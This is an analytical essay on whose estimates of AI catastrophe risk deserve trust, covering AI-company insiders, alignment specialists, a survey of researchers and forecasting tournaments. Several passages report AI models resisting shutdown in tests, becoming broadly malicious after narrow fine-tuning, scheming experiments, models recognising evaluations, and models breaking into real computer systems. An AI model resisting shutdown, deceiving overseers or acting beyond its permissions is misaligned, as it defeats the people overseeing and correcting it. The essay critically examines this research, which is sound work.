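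Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% in a post agreeing with Coxon. He also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He is worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, a process he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected.

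Hubinger's view of present models fits *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which he had helped to review a year earlier. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger therefore learns most from his access about models he considers fairly safe. He can see how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which should help him judge when a superintelligent system might arrive. But he has no such system to examine, so his 10% figure owes less to inside knowledge than it first appears to.

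David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is closer to ordinary testimony. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he described a company that releases a system, waits for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

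OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Nolan's September reporting gives this some support. She reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models entered real computer systems, but also that both were working on more powerful models at the same time. OpenAI's reply doesn't really address Robinson's main point, that fixing problems after they appear is no longer good enough once a single failure can be very large. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company had an immediate answer to Coxon when the Associated Press asked for one.

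Of these insiders, only Coxon worked on making models more capable. Hubinger and Marks specialise in alignment and oversight, and Robinson wrote safety reports. Calling them all "the people who build AI" obscures the fact that most of them have the job of looking for danger.

### Pay, shares and publicity

Staff at AI companies can earn enormous sums if AI succeeds. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, according to Wired reporting summarised in TBPN Digest's *Swyx on Meta's AI talent raid* (2025). In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares could lose a great deal if the public decided the product was lethal and governments stopped its development.

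Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in a 2024 letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Barrabi, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research about the risks, and that its communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are.

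Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings serve their commercial interests. Investors may be attracted to a product that is said to be powerful enough to take over the world. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that critics describe the warnings as "fear-mongering" or a calculated attempt to win over investors. Others think the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Many people took Hubinger's post for marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale.

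This suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive warns of danger and asks for rules in the same speech, but it explains Hubinger's post less well. Saying that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone might impress an investor, but it's hard to see what Anthropic gains when its own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for controlling it. Robinson's description of a broken culture doesn't make OpenAI look good either. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported in November that Anthropic's share prospectus acknowledges existential risk. That is weak evidence in either direction, because companies have to disclose risks to investors and could be sued for leaving one out.

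Coxon made the most visible financial sacrifice for his opinion. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he told Axios that he still has equity in OpenAI. A warning that costs the speaker money deserves more weight than a reassurance that earns them money, because the person giving the warning is unlikely to be lying, though they can still be mistaken.

People who build frontier models may also have a bias that has little to do with money. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their most dangerous kind of agent with almost no effect on projected revenue. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that the companies persist because many of their leaders and staff believe superintelligent AI will either save the world or destroy it, though he admits he isn't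 certain. If he is right, people who join these companies are inclined to expect something enormous from AI, and giving up their shares would not change that.

### Bengio's appeal and the people who stay

On 8 October Bengio published his appeal to frontier researchers, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He grants that they have real reasons to stay at the companies, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he asks those who truly put safety first to leave, because he thinks their work there is not slowing the race enough.

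Bengio's appeal creates a problem for anyone who wants to defer to practitioners. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 put the chance of catastrophe by some date at 20% and 60 put it at 2%. Their average is 9.2%. If half of the worried researchers follow his advice and leave, the average among those who remain falls to 6.5%, and if all of them leave, it falls to 2%. The company's staff would sound much more reassuring even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

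Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the former head of its mission alignment team, Joshua Achiam, both left in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Their departures don't show that either was especially worried, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Those who leave lose access to unreleased models, so what they know about them soon goes out of date.

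People who stay, as Hubinger did, aren't necessarily confident either. Coxon described a mood of near resignation, in which people accept the race and try to make their part of it safe, even if they think it could spiral out of control. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

Bengio has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In his appeal, he asks researchers to join it or similar groups. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio says he has never been more confident that AI can remain under human control. The 2023 essay on the pioneers advised readers to be sceptical when a celebrated older researcher proposes a grand new scheme for AI. Its example was LeCun's I-JEPA, but the advice also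 applies to LawZero.

### Building and forecasting

Building a system and predicting its effects on society are different skills. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how models behave, which practitioners know best. It also depends on who gets hold of the models, how governments respond and whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Training a network doesn't give researchers practice in judging those other factors. Bengio partly avoids this problem by arguing, as Russell does, about how little risk anyone should accept. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction would be too much. That is a value judgement, on which a deep learning researcher has no special authority.

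Practitioners also disagree about how things will turn out. Marks says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. But Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026), published before the summer's incidents, reported that most people at these companies were still optimistic that they could steer the technology without damage to society.

Newport, who works outside the companies, doubts that the agents they are building can become superintelligent on their own. Such an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Newport thinks most agents are harmless, but he expects serious accidents from those that have hacking tools, few safety checks and days to run without supervision. This is close to Wooldridge's prediction of a disaster that people survive. Newport and Hubinger know about the same break-ins, and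 Hubinger has seen far more of the models, but they disagree mainly about a system that neither has seen.

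## The case for trusting alignment specialists

Alignment specialists work full time on how future AI systems might behave. The case for trusting them is that this has become a separate subject, with its own concepts, experiments and literature. Someone skilled in AI generally doesn't necessarily know these, much as a skilled programmer isn't necessarily an expert on computer security.

The central worry in alignment research is loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines this as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Much of the argument for expecting it rests on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones because these help with almost any goal. For example, a robot built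 to make paperclips might resist its owner's attempt to switch it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking their work.

Some of the specialists' distinctions have practical consequences. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. This is *reward hacking*, and a better reward could fix it. Now suppose the reward is right, but all the dirt during training was in the kitchen, so the robot learns to go to the kitchen. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, and a better reward wouldn't help because the reward was already right. A researcher who knew only about the first problem might think that an AI system with the right objective must be safe. Even Russell's account of the danger, which emphasises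 badly specified objectives, fits the first problem better than the second.

### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how well AI researchers know this material. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Academic researchers made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3%, AI safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%.

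Field asked respondents how familiar they were with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". For instrumental convergence, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 33% for the alignment problem itself, and only 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

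According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who said they knew the concept "well" or "a fair amount". Another 16% must have said they knew a little. So at least 37% knew something about it, and some of the other 63% had come across the name.

The test measured vocabulary as well as understanding. Many respondents also did badly on the harder machine learning terms. For example, 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a kind of probability model. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them evidently had the idea without knowing the specialists' term for it.

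Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found that certain answers tended to go together. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer of the safety terms. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

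Average agreement differed by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
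| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but much more on whether people could still switch the system off. The two outlooks also overlap more than their names suggest. Since 77% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

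### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Krueger's recollection of colleagues who dismissed arguments they didn't know supports this. If Field is right, the opinions of sceptics who haven't read the research deserve little weight.

Some of Field's figures fit this explanation. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

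This comparison included very few specialists. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people if all 111 answered the question. The published shares fit 86 answers better, which would mean eight. Only seven seem to have rated the statements, because every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven. Most came through the Cambridge fellowship on which Field did his research. Their answers differ too much from everyone else's for one unusual respondent to explain the gap, but a handful of people recruited largely from one programme can't represent a whole profession. They may also account for much of the correlation, since they both knew the terms and were worried.

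The survey's results are also uncertain because about 90% of those invited didn't respond, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Causation may also run the other way. Someone who starts to worry about AI will probably read about it and learn the terms, while someone who thinks the worry is silly has less reason to. This selection is even stronger among people who make a career of alignment. People who doubt that acupuncture works rarely train as acupuncturists, so agreement among acupuncturists is weak evidence that it works. To some extent, the same is true of agreement among alignment specialists that AI is dangerous.

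An experiment could separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after reading it. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell called "Myths and Moonshine", which summarises the fears about alignment. Another was from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

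Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but it didn't measurably change their minds. No group read the same excerpt under another name, so we can't tell whether readers were responding to his argument or his reputation.

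This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. It isn't strong, because only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading, which took less than five minutes. Someone might need weeks with the literature to change their mind. Field thinks the two outlooks may be robust worldviews that people are inclined to defend.

The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with machine learning terms than the others, especially the difficult ones. Field attributes this to their focus on future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. People can train a network without knowing what a Markov random field is. Still, anyone who discounts an engineer's opinion about risk because the engineer is unfamiliar with alignment should also discount a specialist's for unfamiliarity with machine learning.

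### Is there a field to be expert in?

A more basic objection is that specialists count as experts only if their field has settled results and predictions that have passed tests. Geology has both, but it isn't clear that research on AI catastrophe does.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in *AI Timelines* about when AI will transform the world. He concluded that such questions "have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". Like the question of extinction, they cut across several disciplines, and he compared answering them to forecasting an election rather than to academic political science. He thought people shouldn't wait for a consensus before acting, because it might come too late. That is a reason to examine the arguments for oneself, but it doesn't give anyone's opinion special authority.

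Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate rather than a coherent field. They judged many of the claims bold but unsubstantiated. Some papers linked the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one included the prediction that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers concluded that people can judge how plausible such futures are but cannot prove or disprove them.

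This is a fair criticism of the papers Bareis and colleagues read, but those papers are a poor sample of alignment specialists' work. They searched in September 2024 and accepted only work in two databases of established journals. According to Uuk and colleagues, most experiments on loss of control appear as preprints and reports, which such a search would miss.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) challenge the specialists themselves. They complain that no single text unites the AI safety community, so they respond to its best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that present training methods will produce AI with alien preferences, and that this AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as support when a chatbot behaves badly, but when one behaves well,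 they reply that its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away a coworker's home-made cookies as a possible plot to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them act friendly.

Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their objection to a theory that fits every observation is still a good one, but it applies less well to specialists with more moderate views. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book, reports that safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether humans would die out. The claim they agree on has not been tested,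 and the reviewer points out that different stories about a takeover call for different research and policies.

### What the experiments have added

Specialists can reply that they now have experimental evidence. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most striking experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first released in February 2025 and later published in Nature. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. They expected it to learn to write bad code, but it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

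Betley and colleagues also checked more mundane explanations. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough, and they suspect that the change depends on the intent the code seems to imply. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a related experiment, which found that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations such as 666.

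This is real experimental science, with controls and a result that other groups have reproduced using different data. But Betley and colleagues hadn't expected the result, and they write that it shows the need for a "mature science of alignment" that could predict such effects. They also describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it gives little support to the older theory that AI would seek power because power is useful. A reader has good reason to trust these researchers' account of their experiment, but less reason to trust anyone's forecast of what the next kind of training will do.

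Long before language models existed, the older theory implied that goal-driven systems would have reason to keep themselves running, as Chin (2026) points out in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Researchers at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have since seen models resist deactivation in adversarial tests, which counts in the theory's favour, but the cause is disputed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an objection by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda that such behaviour may come from conflicting instructions. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown might resist only because it gives the task priority.

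Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether rewarding a model for success makes it seek power. They gave the same 76 prompts to versions of OLMo-3, a small open model, from successive points in training, and had another model judge whether each answer contained reasoning such as how to evade shutdown. If the theory is right, such answers should become more common as reinforcement learning continues. Their share rose from 25% before that stage to 46% early in it, then fell to 12% by the end. The test is rough, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. Still, it tested a falsifiable prediction of the simple version of the theory, and the prediction was wrong for this model.

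Some of the sharpest criticism of such experiments comes from researchers who take the risk seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes, such as the chimp Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Excitement about the work ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in experiments where researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then report that it broke rules to do so.

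Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and no study earned their top mark for realism. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so one would have expected a stronger verdict.

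Part of the verdict may already be out of date. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and on balance they counted against the idea that models understand their own situation. A year later, Coxon called it a daily fact that models know when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues also argue that weak results don't refute the theory, because the danger may appear only in more capable systems. That could well be true, but Barnett's complaint would then apply, because no experiment on a present model could count against the theory.

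This kind of grading still helps readers judge a famous scholar's claims. Russell told the court about evidence that some systems would let people die rather than be switched off. Uuk and colleagues assessed a study of this type, in which 16 models faced invented crises, and noted that a model could keep pursuing its goal only by acting harmfully. The models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. Uuk and colleagues also decline to turn their grades into a probability, because nobody has a tested account of how deception, self-preservation and the rest would combine. When a specialist such as Hubinger estimates the probability of extinction, the estimate goes beyond what these experiments measure.

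## Forecasters and the record of predictions about AI

Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate of extinction within a decade until 2036. Most of the scholars and engineers discussed so far have had few predictions scored, because they rarely attach both a probability and a date to what they expect. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics, routinely give both. A reader might reasonably prefer their judgement to that of a professor who has never tracked the accuracy of their own predictions.

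The case for forecasters grew out of a doubt about experts. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could mean in that case (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock started collecting predictions with clear outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that 284 specialists had on average done worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend.

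A US intelligence research agency sponsored a later tournament from 2011 to 2015. Its results were more encouraging, because some volunteers did consistently better than the rest. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters are about 1.5% of a self-selected group. Their pooled forecasts had an average error score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than regular forecasters' 0.195.

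Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting program, notes that subject specialists often forecast poorly in their own field, but also that superforecasters in one domain need not excel in another. Ballantyne's doubts about trespassing therefore apply to superforecasters too. They earned their record by forecasting elections and wars, mostly less than two years ahead.

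### How scoring works

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ana gives a 30% chance of rain every day, so her Brier score is 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry day, which averages 0.21. Ben gives 75% on four days, three of them wet, and 0% on the other six, all dry. His average is 0.075. Both are well *calibrated*, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. It rained on 30% of the days Ana gave 30%, and on 75% of the days Ben gave 75%. But Ben can also tell wet days from dry ones, an ability called *resolution*.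 *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names calibration and resolution as the two key components of the Brier score. If Ben had rounded his 75% up to 100%, his average would have worsened to 0.1, because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes works well when there are many similar questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

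The Brier score is almost useless for comparing forecasts of extinction. If one person gives a 3% chance of extinction by some date, another gives 0.38%, and the date passes safely, they score 0.0009 and 0.00001. The scores differ by less than 0.001, although the first forecast was about eight times higher. Because humanity can go extinct only once, there won't be the great many such questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart.

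### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the format. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups to compare reasons and revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

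The institute could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say. The closer their predictions are, the better they score.

Hadshar published the median estimates for AI with the institute, and they were far apart. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

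| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants who expected little danger argued that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would fight back. Those who expected more danger replied that an AI might improve itself until it found a way, and would need to succeed only once. The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

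Participants also had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. That explanation fits the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

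In reciprocal scoring, people who were better at guessing others' answers gave lower estimates of risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores are not much evidence that they know what will happen in 2100.

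The experts weren't a fair sample of AI experts either. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction. Polls of AI researchers reach far more people, but respondents don't have to defend their answers for four months.

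A more awkward problem for both groups is that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey of the public, the institute found that the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A member of the institute's staff thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, but the effect would have to be far smaller for the difference between 0.38% and 3% to mean anything precise. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that "we don't know how to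 elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### The first results

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Language models did much better than expected on three benchmarks: MATH, which tests competition mathematics; MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3%, and domain experts at 8.6%. On a yes-or-no Brier score, where 1 is the worst possible result, those forecasts would score 0.95 and 0.84. Across the four AI results, superforecasters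 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

These four mistakes were probably related, since language models improved at everything at once. But forecasters made the same kind of mistake in another test, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress there too, and the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

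Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Superforecasters may have partly offset their worse results elsewhere with better ones on green technology, where change was slower than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will do well on hydrogen and badly on AI, and overall accuracy does not show this difference.

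Both groups comfortably beat a sample of the educated public, but neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat that rule. The institute attributes the rule's success partly to the questions, many of which concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The rule is no help in predicting extinction, because it always predicts survival and would be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

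The most important result here is that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The case for deferring to superforecasters is that people who have been right about things we can check are more likely to be right about things we can't. If that holds for AI risk, the more accurate participants should have leaned towards higher or lower estimates than the less accurate ones, but they didn't. A reader who listened only to the participants with the best records would therefore have no consistent reason to become more or less worried.

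This removes the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to 3%. Their record was supposed to make up for their lack of specialist knowledge, but so far there is no sign that forecasters with better records favor a particular answer on extinction. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to the question, since thirty-eight questions are few and everyone in the tournament was fairly good, which makes a correlation harder to find.

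The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show they were right about the risk, because a very capable system isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Hadshar's figures give a rough idea of how much the assumed speed of progress affects risk estimates. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, and they put it at 1% when the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. So even superforecasters who accepted that they had underestimated the speed of AI progress would still put the risk well below the experts' estimates.

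### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people who disagreed even more. It recruited eleven "concerned" specialists and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the median concerned participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

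The size of that gap is weak evidence about experts and forecasters in general, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose people who strongly disagreed, and recruited the concerned group through referrals from its funder, Open Philanthropy, and from effective altruists. The more informative result is that the gap hardly closed, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This makes it harder to argue that superforecasters would become more concerned if they knew the literature, as Field suspected sceptical AI researchers would.

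The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. But the answer to one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than twenty. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody will observe before 2030.

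Much of the disagreement concerned timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The 0.12% figure alone therefore doesn't show that these forecasters consider AI harmless.

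The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. A commenter on the study argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group with a good predictive record is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too. That's reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that superforecasters underestimated AI because they assumed slow change.

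### The monthly panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer science professors, economists, policy researchers and staff of leading AI companies.

In the first three rounds, a person's profession, such as whether they were a professor or worked in industry, barely predicted their forecasts of AI progress. The institute compared the professions two at a time on each relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts, however, disagreed a great deal.

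One of those early forecasts can already be checked. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems on 8 September 2026, as Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, was proved in November. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

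A 60% forecast for an event that happens gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the panel did less well on timing. A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is 4% a year, but the first solution took only about one year.

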